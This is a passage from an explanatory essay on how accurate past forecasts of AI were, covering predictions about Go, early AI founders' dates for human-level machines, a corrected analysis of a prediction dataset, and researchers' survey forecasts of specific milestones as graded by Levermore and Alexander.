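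Brooks is a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory. He told Ford that 2200 was "just a guess", and according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), he expected the machines of 2029 to be only as smart as a mouse. He wrote in a 2019 blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, that he wished he had said 2300 and was now using that year in his talks. No forecast he made about Go before 2016 has surfaced. He told Ford that AlphaGo doesn't know what a game is or that humans exist, but that was two years after the match.

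In a comment under that post, a reader argued that Go was a reason for more optimism, because AI experts had said in 2014 that a winning program was at least ten years away. The reader added that cars could talk to one another. Brooks replied that these points were irrelevant to his argument. His argument was that a machine with human-level intelligence could drive a car, so AGI can't come before cars that drive themselves anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next thirty to fifty years, so Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far away.

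Brooks was right that a mistake about Go doesn't affect the logic of this argument. But the mistake is relevant to his second premise, because someone could have made the same argument in 1997 about Go instead of driving: AGI must be able to play Go, Go will take a hundred years, so AGI will take at least a hundred years. That argument is as valid as Brooks's, and it failed because an informed person's estimate for Go was far too late.

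Urmson's estimate is also less clear than Brooks suggested. Another reader quoted interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by thirty to fifty years of gradual spread. Brooks answered that the longer figure was for cars with no restrictions on where they can go. Even if Brooks read Urmson correctly, his argument only rules out AGI before some year between 2049 and 2069, and gives no reason to choose 2300.

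Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, fits the description in the argument from Go almost exactly. He told Ford that AGI might take fifty years or a hundred, but that he wasn't sure. He thought machines would first have to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. He said it would probably take ten years to find a way to do this and make it useful, and he didn't know how many more problems would remain after that.

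But there is no sign that LeCun thought Go was out of reach. His own laboratory was building a Go program, which *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-Term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) described four months before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* said the program's results hinted that people might soon lose their lead at Go. LeCun himself doesn't seem to have predicted a date for this. Netimperative reports that he congratulated DeepMind after the match and then asked whether it could get the same result without first training the network on existing games.

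Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, told Ford that AGI might come in 2030 with phenomenal luck, more likely in 2050, and in the worst case in 2130. His most likely date was 32 years away, so he does not belong with the people who expect AGI in fifty to a hundred years. He argues that deep learning alone will not produce AGI, but that is consistent with expecting the missing parts by 2050.

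Marcus did write about Go before the match with Lee. Afflictor's *The Go Journey Is Still Not Over* reprints part of his January 2016 article, in which he pointed out that Fan Hui ranked only 633rd in the world and that DeepMind had not yet mastered the game. Lee's loss two months later did not prove Marcus wrong, because he gave no date and what he wrote was true at the time.

| Person | On Go, before Lee Sedol lost | On AGI |
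|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | A hundred years or longer (1997) | No date in his remarks on Go |
| David Levy | 2035 or thereabouts | No date in his 2016 article |
| Rémi Coulom | About 10 years (2014) | No date with his Go forecast |
| Ken Thompson | Pessimistic, no exact date (2012) | No date with his Go forecast |
| Nick Bostrom | About a decade (2014) | Interviewed by Ford, no date under his name in the list |
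| Rodney Brooks | No forecast has surfaced | 2200 (2018), then 2300 (2019) |
| Yann LeCun | No date, but his laboratory was building a program | 50 or 100 years (2018) |
| Gary Marcus | "Still not over", no date (January 2016) | 2050, or from 2030 to 2130 (2018) |

LeCun and Marcus gave these answers four years before ChatGPT appeared, and neither man need still hold them in 2026.

### Why surveys cannot settle it

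Surveys of AI researchers cover hundreds of people, but they can't show whether those who were wrong about Go are the ones who now put AGI fifty to a hundred years away. The respondents are anonymous, and the first AI Impacts survey came too late to record what they had expected of Go.

The respondents also change from one round to the next. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counts 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022, or 6%, who had also answered in 2016. Comparing the medians of two rounds therefore doesn't show whether individual people changed their minds.

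One study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), followed the same people over time. In late 2019, the team wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016. Of these, 84 (24%) replied, and the team could match 49 to their earlier answers. The year by which these 49 people's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062, which was 46 years away in 2016, to 2076, which was 57 years away in 2019.

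With so few people, the 14-year shift was not statistically significant and may be due entirely to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that these researchers became more pessimistic, or that individual researchers hold steady views. The 49 may also have leaned towards late dates from the start. Of the people who replied, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, against 29% of those who did not reply. Among researchers first surveyed in 2019, those with Asian degrees gave timelines about half as long as those with North American ones. This difference can't explain the shift, because the same people answered both times.

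The group as a whole looked much steadier. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 survey's even-odds date by their own method and got 2058. The researchers they surveyed for the first time in 2019 gave 2060. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the new respondents were asked about an easier target, machines that beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Still, two largely different sets of researchers gave nearly the same date, which suggests that opinion across the field may have been stable even if individual researchers' views were not.

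### Three senses of "the same people"

The argument from Go can still hold if different individuals made the two predictions. "The same people" could also mean members of the same profession, or people who forecast in the same way.

If the question is about the same individuals, an error about Go is evidence about the judgement of the person who made it. Coulom's Go forecast was off by eight years, which is a reason to be a little more careful with his other forecasts but not to doubt LeCun, who never made that forecast.

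If "the people" means AI researchers as a profession, one researcher's error can count against another's forecast when both come from the same habit or blind spot. One plausible example is assuming that work will continue at its present scale. Levy overlooked newcomers like DeepMind, and AI researchers who expect AGI in 2090 may be making the same assumption. But this argument needs evidence of what the profession as a whole expected, and nobody collected that evidence for Go.

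AI researchers have also made predictions that were too early. In 1968, Levy bet two leading researchers, John McCarthy and Donald Michie, £500 that he would not lose a chess match to a computer within ten years, and he won. If Coulom's error about Go is evidence that today's researchers predict too late, McCarthy's error about chess is evidence that they predict too early, and nobody can say which should count for more. An error shared by the whole profession would also apply to its optimists. Kurzweil was working on AI at Google when he gave Ford the date 2029, so if AI researchers tend to predict too late, that date is too late as well.

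The third meaning, that both groups forecast in the same way, fits the facts best. Many Go forecasters thought about the problem and named a number, without a calculation that anyone else could check. Ford's eighteen dates look as if they were reached in much the same way. Thirteen of them are an exact multiple of ten years from 2018, including three at fifty years, three at a hundred and two at 150. Hut's forecast for Go was also a round hundred years. People who had worked out a date from data would be unlikely to arrive at round numbers so often.

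Alexander suspects that survey respondents work this way too, choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable. He cites Platt's law, the observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted dates would all have moved six years later if researchers only chose a number of years, and not at all if they had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new. The typical date for the specific milestones in the surveys moved by three years, which Alexander reads as about halfway between the two.

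Like the people who guessed about Go, the people who guess about AGI are relying on unaided judgment. Unaided guesses about Go missed in both directions, and some were too late by decades. This is a reason to put a much wider range around each AGI date, not to expect AGI sooner than guessed. A guess of 2099 is then compatible with AGI in 2040 or in 2200. The same correction applies to anyone who says 2029 on instinct.

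### When a past error is fair evidence

A forecaster's past errors matter to the extent that the new forecast rests on that person's judgement. Brooks bases the year 2300 only on his own judgement, so readers have little besides his record on other forecasts to judge it by. But anyone can check his argument from driverless cars by looking at whether driving is easier than AGI and how quickly the cars are spreading. Dismissing that argument because he once got a date wrong would be a personal attack, even if he did get it wrong.

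Past errors also count against a forecaster only if he made them. Brooks should be judged on his own forecasts, and he was right about two whose dates have passed. He told Ford in 2018 that Uber would not have flying taxis in 2020. The next year, after Elon Musk had promised a million Teslas able to drive themselves, Brooks predicted that no Tesla would be working as a driverless taxi on 31 December 2020. A critic who blames Brooks for other people's mistakes about Go and leaves out his correct forecasts is selecting evidence to fit a conclusion.

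Those successes don't much support the year 2300, though, because both were forecasts that something would *not* happen within about two years. Someone who simply doubts every announcement can get many such forecasts right, and will keep getting them right until the thing happens.

### Two records across two games

Levy's career shows how judging forecasters by their records can go wrong. By his own account in HuffPost UK, he won his 1968 bet and then another that extended it by five years. He also predicted, correctly, that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. All three were forecasts that something would not happen yet, but he also published an article naming 1997 as the first year in which a chess program would win a match against a reigning world champion, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that year. Anyone who judged forecasters by their records in 2010 would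 have ranked Levy near the top and believed his prediction of 2035 for Go, which was 19 years too late.

Levy's chess and Go forecasts required different knowledge. In his chess article, he asked when "brute force" programs would beat Kasparov, so he was judging how far a working method could improve. No such method existed for Go when he first gave his date, and he took that as a reason to expect slow progress. His successful chess forecast showed that he understood chess programs, but it was no evidence that he could predict when somebody would invent a new way to play Go, even though both forecasts were about computers playing board games. The difference between Go and AGI is far larger than the one between chess and Go.

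Thompson's record would have been more useful. Around 1980, participants at a world championship for chess programs were asked when a computer would beat the human champion, and Thompson recalled that everyone else had been far too optimistic. His own forecast is recorded as "by 2011", which was correct if he meant it as a deadline, since Deep Blue won in 1997. But he remembered himself as the pessimist in the group, so he probably meant 2011 as an estimate, which was 14 years too late. In 2012 he was pessimistic again, this time about Go, and he was wrong again. Someone who knew about his chess forecast and shifted his Go forecast earlier would have done well.

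Two errors are weak evidence of bias, however. A forecaster who is as likely to be too early as too late will be too late twice in a row one time in four. Thompson's second error also wasn't independent of the first, because he told the Turing centenary audience the story of the 1980 chess forecasts just before they voted. He was in effect using the argument from broken promises, that because people had been too optimistic about chess, the audience should distrust early dates for Go. He drew this lesson from the other participants' chess forecasts, even though his own had been too late.

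## What does the record of AGI predictions since the 1950s show?

Several founders of AI made overly optimistic forecasts between 1957 and 1970. Most of their colleagues left no forecasts, and in a 1972 poll, about three quarters of the computer scientists who answered expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years. Many people nevertheless conclude about AGI, as Thompson did from chess, that AI researchers have always promised too much too soon.

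### What the founders said

The funder Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether past AI hype was a reason to distrust present forecasts, so Luke Muehlhauser read the original sources of many early predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but found that people commonly exaggerate what the best-known predictions claimed.

Alan Turing's 1950 forecast was about conversation, a narrower target than AGI. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing estimated that machines would pass 30% of the time by 2000. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the forecast in that form on one page, but on the next gives it as the claim that an AI "will pass the Turing test by 2000". The second version leaves out the 30% figure, which makes the forecast seem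 much stronger than it was.

Herbert Simon made several predictions in a 1957 talk, which he and Allen Newell published the next year. Some were narrow and had a date, such as the predictions that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. The chess forecast was thirty years too early. Simon also made a general prediction without a date, that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The narrow and general forecasts were more closely related than they look now, because many early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would lead to understanding human thought.

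Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, though people often cite a 1965 book. He doubts it was about human-level AI, because Simon went on to list work people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some service jobs and some kinds of problem solving.

That defence only partly works. Simon was applying the economic idea of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines are *relatively* weakest, so his list is compatible with machines that can do every job. In that sentence, he did predict that machines would have the abilities of AGI by 1980. He did not necessarily predict HLMI, which also requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task.

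I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, gave the clearest numbers. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. This range applied only if someone built one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Good expected such a machine to design a better one and set off an intelligence explosion. In 1962 he predicted this for 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

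Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he wrote, more firmly, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described events he had never seen. The article also calls Turing "Ronald" and claims that Shakey, a robot that could barely move down a straight corridor, could travel around the moon for months. Minsky later said that at the time he had shared John McCarthy's view that success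 might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. Even without the *Life* quotation, Minsky's own words from 1967 put him among the optimists.

The evidence about McCarthy's early expectations is a second-hand account from 25 years later. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building "a fully intelligent machine in a decade". This describes a goal, and people often aim for more than they expect. By 1977 at the latest, McCarthy was saying that building one would take five to 500 years and require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy had started out about as hopeful as Simon and Minsky.

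| Made in | Forecaster | Target | Date | General intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Passing the Turing test 30% of the time | 2000 | No |
| 1957 | Simon | Chess champion, and music that critics value | 1967 | No |
| 1957 | Simon | The range of problems that people have tackled | "Visible future" | Yes |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Yes |
| 1960 | Simon | "Any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Yes, as a claim about ability |
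| 1962 | Good | An intelligence explosion | 1978 | Yes |
| 1963 | McCarthy, according to Moravec | "A fully intelligent machine" | 1973 | Yes, but as a goal |
| 1967 | Minsky | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Yes |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life* | An average person's general intelligence | 1973–1978 | Yes, but he denied it |
| 1970 | Good | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | 1984–2004 | Yes |

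The table has five dated forecasts of general intelligence, excluding the doubtful McCarthy and *Life* entries. Good made three of them, and two other men made one each. All five predicted dates that were too early.

### What their colleagues thought

The earliest known survey of experts appeared in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) by Donald Michie, one of the two researchers who had bet against Levy on chess. The article reported a poll from the previous year of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so all anyone could do was record samples of subjective opinion.

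Respondents to the poll estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary of the poll, reports that almost all of them expected it to take more than twenty years, and that they divided roughly equally between 20, 50 and more than 50. These statements are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that about a third chose twenty years. Muehlhauser gives percentages from another publication of the results: 27% expected such a system in twenty years or less, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty. It is therefore safer to say that about three quarters of respondents expected to wait more than twenty years.

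These answers are much more cautious than Simon's or Minsky's, but many of them were still wrong. The 27% were proved wrong by 1992, and the 32% by 2022. Grace (2015) wrote in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. That share is now 42%, and it can only fall until AGI arrives. Even the poll therefore gives some support to the argument from broken promises, although the typical respondent was far less wrong than the famous quotations suggest.

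By Grace's count, 63 people answered the poll's question, while the largest collection of AI predictions includes only eleven other people who made predictions before 1980. Even if all eleven expected AGI within twenty years, they and the optimists in the poll would make up about 28 of the 74 people, or 38%.

However, the poll can't show what researchers believed in 1960, when some of the respondents may have been as optimistic as Simon. By the time of the poll, the mood had changed after several disappointments, including an official American report of 1966 that found no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific text. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, called machines "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought.

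For the earlier period there are only published remarks, and most publications on AI contained no forecast of human-level machines. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it than those who expected a revolution. This is plausible, but he found only one clear sceptic among the early AI scientists, Claude Shannon. Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth conference where AI got its name, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

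The optimists did not persuade everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

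The quotations are therefore good evidence of what Simon, Good and Minsky thought, and the poll is better evidence of what the field thought in 1972. Nobody knows what the ordinary AI researcher expected in 1960. In a footnote to *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) also concede that experts who choose to publish a date may think differently from the rest of their field, and they give Michie's poll as their only example.

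In 1965, it would have been hard to know whom to believe about AI. Armstrong and his co-authors point out that some of the Dartmouth organisers had built working computers and solved hard problems by making simple models of them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, argued that year that the field had a pattern of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. The organisers deserved more trust by any reasonable test of expertise, but Dreyfus turned out to be right. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists after fewer than fifteen hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than forty. He admits that he can't read Dreyfus without hindsight.

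After about 1973, predictions of AGI nearly stopped. The collection that Grace used contains only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three extended trends in computing power until they matched an estimate for the brain. Muehlhauser concludes that the commercial boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions on one narrow subject. In 1984 senior researchers held a panel to warn their own field against overselling, and introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. Promises of AGI came in a burst before 1971 and, after a gap of about twenty years, in a second wave that began with futurists in the 1990s, so it is misleading to say that researchers have promised AGI continuously for seventy years.

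### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Most claims about the overall record come from the dataset that Armstrong and Sotala analysed in 2012. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, gathered 257 predictions made since 1950 from the literature, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median expert's date if a source reported the opinions of several experts. A poll of 67 computer scientists therefore counts the same as one remark by a journalist.

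One of Armstrong and Sotala's two main conclusions was that predictions cluster. Of 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 that they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 that they classed as non-expert. If forecasts were spread evenly over the next 75 years, a ten-year window would contain about 13% of them.

The second finding was that experts did no better than non-experts. The two groups' predictions looked almost identical, and both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. The authors inferred that experts and non-experts were probably reaching their dates in similar ways, and that expertise added nothing. This supported the claim in argument (c) that experts' dates carry no information.

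It was also a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace explained on the AI Impacts blog that the public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for how each prediction was reached, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. It was used for 62 predictions and not for the other 33, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala had given for experts and non-experts.

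The comparison of experts with non-experts therefore mixed the two groups. Kurzweil, Brooks, Good and Moravec each appeared in both, depending on whether they had given reasons on that occasion. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, called himself "naturally embarrassed" and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. Their 2014 paper had already repeated the claim, so it still appears in two places.

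Armstrong redid the comparison with better groups of forecasters. Researchers working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, and futurists did so in 47%. The figure was 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of that last group's predictions put AGI more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of AGI researchers' predictions. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little, but the predictions no longer look similar across all groups.

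These differences don't show that any group is accurate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose careers working on it, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody knew when AGI would arrive. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this kind of selection can shift a group's median by around two decades, and that the tendency to publish forecasts of earlier dates shifts it by less than one decade. Both figures are AI Impacts' own rough judgements.

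The correction does not remove the clustering or the wide disagreement. The clustering appears in the full set of 95 predictions, no matter how the forecasters are labeled. Even without the seven predictions for dates after 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, and two forecasters could easily differ by 50 years.

Neither result is much evidence about AI researchers in general, though. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts by individuals in a later version of the collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s (18), and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). The contractors who gathered the predictions worked for an institute whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the futurist circle. They collected predictions that were easy for them to find, and Muehlhauser thinks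 people with other contacts might have collected a fairly different set.

### Is AGI always twenty years away?

The Maes-Garreau law, one of two sayings that might explain the cluster, is that people predict AGI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate. They rejected the law because only 12 of the predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Their test didn't use the misread column.

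The other saying, that AGI is always the same distance away, is harder to dismiss. One version, Platt's law, puts the distance at thirty years, and other versions put it at twenty. Good's predictions fit the saying well, since his central dates were 20 years away in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970. In a second report, Muehlhauser (2016) judged by eye from a chart of all the known predictions that the median had moved later by about one year per calendar year. He suggested that people with no real idea choose a figure between ten and fifty years, because less than ten seems too soon when nobody can see a path, and more than fifty seems overconfident.

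If forecasters always put AGI the same number of years away, that would not prove they are foolish. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery that has about a 3.4% chance of happening each year. The chance of going twenty years without it is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median arrival date is twenty years away. If the discovery hasn't happened by next year, the median will still be twenty years away. An honest forecaster who was sure of the 3.4% would say "twenty years" every year until it happened, although after several decades she should begin to suspect that the true chance is lower. AI Impacts found weak evidence that forecasters prefer dates about twenty years ahead, but little evidence that bias was the cause.

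Surveys allow a better test because they put similar questions to many people in different years. In the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, the predicted date for HLMI has moved earlier with every round. The last column below gives the date each round would have produced if researchers had still expected HLMI to be as many years away as they did in 2016.

| Answers from | Even-odds date for HLMI | Years away | Date at a constant 45 years |
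|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2067 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2068 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2069 |

In the about eight years between the first round and the last, the predicted date came 27 years closer. Eight of those years are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are due to respondents naming earlier dates. The predicted date was about thirty years away at some point between 2022 and 2023, but the gap did not stay at thirty years.

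Older surveys don't show a constant distance to AGI either. The median answer to Michie's poll was about fifty years, if the people who chose the middle option meant its upper end. In a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, published in 2014, the median date for machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person was 2050, then 36 years away. In the small group that Zhang and colleagues followed from 2016 to 2019, the predicted date moved 14 years later, whereas a constant distance would have moved it only three, though the shift may have been due to chance.

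So "always twenty years away" fairly summarizes Good's predictions and roughly describes many published predictions up to 2012, but it is false of the recent surveys. Dismissing the date of 2042 because researchers always give the same number of years relies on a pattern that those researchers no longer follow.

The break doesn't make 2042 right. The biggest change, twelve years, came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT was released. Respondents may have learned something important from it about how fast AI was improving, but they may also have overreacted to an impressive program, which is how Dreyfus explained the optimism of the 1960s.

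## How accurate were AI researchers' survey forecasts of specific milestones?

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave dates for HLMI and for much smaller achievements, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. Many of the smaller dates have passed, which provides a rare track record for a large group of AI researchers. The 2016 group was close on the number of tasks machines would manage by early 2023, but much less accurate about which ones. The 2022 group predicted dates that were too late for many of the same tasks, including three that machines had already done.

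### Thirty-two tasks

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording of the 32 narrow tasks, which range from winning at poker to proving new theorems. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to.

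Each researcher saw four randomly chosen tasks. Some gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats measure the same beliefs, but the second often produced later dates. For the school essay, researchers who gave years put the chance at 50% within seven years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty.

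The random assignment also made the samples small. Between 24 and 52 people considered each task, and roughly half of them named years. Both people who later graded the forecasts used the answers given in years, so a typical median in their tables comes from about twenty people rather than all 352.

### The Go question

One of the 32 tasks was about Go. Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both versions of the question and got a 50% chance of success within 17.6 years, or by late 2033. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when the survey opened, so this was not a forecast of when a program would first beat the best players, though it is easy to misread as a failed forecast of AlphaGo.

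The researchers were predicting when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The question included a note that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. A program would therefore have to match AlphaGo after about one two-thousandth as many games.

That forecast concerns how efficiently machines learn, and neither grader thought any program had done it by 2023. The researchers who named years gave it a 50% chance of happening within eight and a half years, or by around the end of 2024. If no program had done it by then, their date was too early, but people who cite the question as a failure to foresee AlphaGo are claiming that the date was too late.

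### Two people grade the same list

Levermore (2023) graded the forecasts as of February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Since a laboratory could take up to a year to carry out a feasible task, he compared what machines had publicly done by February 2023 with the probabilities researchers had given for each task becoming feasible within five and a half years. He judged that machines had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated from the sum of the probabilities that researchers had expected about 9.

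His verdicts also allow a rough test of calibration.

| Chance within five and a half years | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

For the Brier score, Levermore rounded each chance down to the nearest of the three points that researchers had given, and rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. That leaves 24 tasks at 10%, of which six happened, seven tasks at 50%, and one at 90%, which happened:

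(6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) ÷ 32 = 0.21

He worried that the rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it made little difference. Linear interpolation between their three points gives a probability of 0.22 at five and a half years.

The researchers' score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every task a 50% chance, but 0.25 is easy to beat. Someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks to happen, but had no idea which, could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. Because that is almost the same as the researchers' score, most of their accuracy came from getting the overall pace right.

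Levermore also tested whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first, by shuffling their dates among the tasks at random. The score rose to 0.31, but this overstates the evidence that they did, because he shuffled only once and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Of the eight tasks to which the researchers gave even odds or better, machines had done four, and luck alone would produce four or more about one time in five. The researchers may have known something about the order, but the record is too short to show it clearly. In Levermore's view, AI had moved faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

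His most useful test of the arguments from past forecasts was to shift every date in the same direction. The arguments from Go and from broken promises each imply that shifting experts' dates in one direction would make them more accurate.

| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

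Every shift made the score worse, so these forecasts show no general tendency to be too early or too late. But the difference between 0.21 and 0.24 depends on one or two tasks, since changing a task from "not done" to "done" moves the score by 0.025 if the researchers had given it a 10% chance. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks done was 7 to 15.

Alexander graded the list in June 2023 by comparing dates and reached much the same result. He found that the dates by which researchers gave even odds of success were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Machines had missed only one milestone that researchers were 90% sure they would reach by then, which was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

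The two men agree on 31 of the 32 tasks. They disagree on the high-school history essay: Alexander thought AI could write it by 2023, and Levermore thought it could not. The essay had to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. Teachers disagree about which essays deserve high grades, and it isn't clear whether software that looks for machine-written text counts as a plagiarism detector, so either verdict is consistent with the wording.

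Counting the essay as done would help the researchers under Alexander's method but hurt them under Levermore's. Alexander is especially impressed by the essay forecast because its even-odds date was 2023, which he considers exactly right. Levermore would have scored it as a 10% forecast of something that happened, because the even-odds date was seven years away, beyond his limit of five and a half. The researchers' overall score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.24.

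Both gradings also depend heavily on ChatGPT. Alexander's judges credited it with five of the tasks, all of which are among Levermore's ten. If OpenAI had released it a few months later, Levermore might have counted only five completed tasks, compared with the nine expected, and concluded that the researchers had been too optimistic. Because so many of the results depend on one system, the 32 tasks amount to far fewer than 32 separate tests of foresight.

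### The 2022 forecasts

In summer 2022, AI Impacts repeated the questions with the same wording, and 738 researchers answered. Alexander graded their forecasts a year later and found that nine tasks had become feasible before the date by which the researchers had given them a 50% chance, and none had become feasible on time or later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of becoming feasible so early.

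AI had already reached three of those nine milestones when the researchers answered. In 2019, the poker program Pluribus beat a group of professionals that included a World Series of Poker champion, and all three of Alexander's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. The researchers nevertheless gave 2027 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of playing well enough to win the World Series. They gave 2025 for sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes and for writing simple Python programs, but Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

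A researcher who knew about Pluribus might have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the task as harder than it was. Alexander answers this objection with the five tasks that he credits to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. Nobody had publicly done those tasks when the researchers answered, so the objection doesn't apply to them, yet the dates by which researchers gave them a 50% chance of being achieved were still four to ten years away.

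But his count of nine forecasts that were too late and none that were too early is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. He graded the forecasts in 2023, and the earliest year by which the 2022 researchers gave any task even odds was 2024. Since none of the predicted dates had passed, no forecast could yet have proved too early, and the forecast for any task that machines had already done had to be too late, however good the researchers were at forecasting.

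Counting how many unlikely milestones were reached is a fairer test. If each of 32 tasks has a 10% chance of being achieved within a year, about three should be. Leaving out the three that had already been achieved, six were, and researchers had given most of them less than a 10% chance. The forecasts therefore do look too slow. But five of the six came from one system, so the 2022 group may have made one large mistake, underestimating how capable language models were about to become, rather than six separate ones.

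Alexander's gradings are also inconsistent in places. He lists two tasks, making a new video of a scene from a different angle and transcribing accented speech, as done in 2021 and 2022 when he grades the first survey, but as not done when he grades the second. Had he counted both tasks as done the second time, the 2022 researchers' forecasts would have looked even less accurate, since the researchers predicted 2027 for both.

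The researchers were no better at predicting the order in which machines would do the tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they predicted and the actual order. Angry Birds came first in their forecasts, as it had in the 2016 group's combined forecast, but machines had still not achieved it.

### Did the 2016 researchers get lucky?

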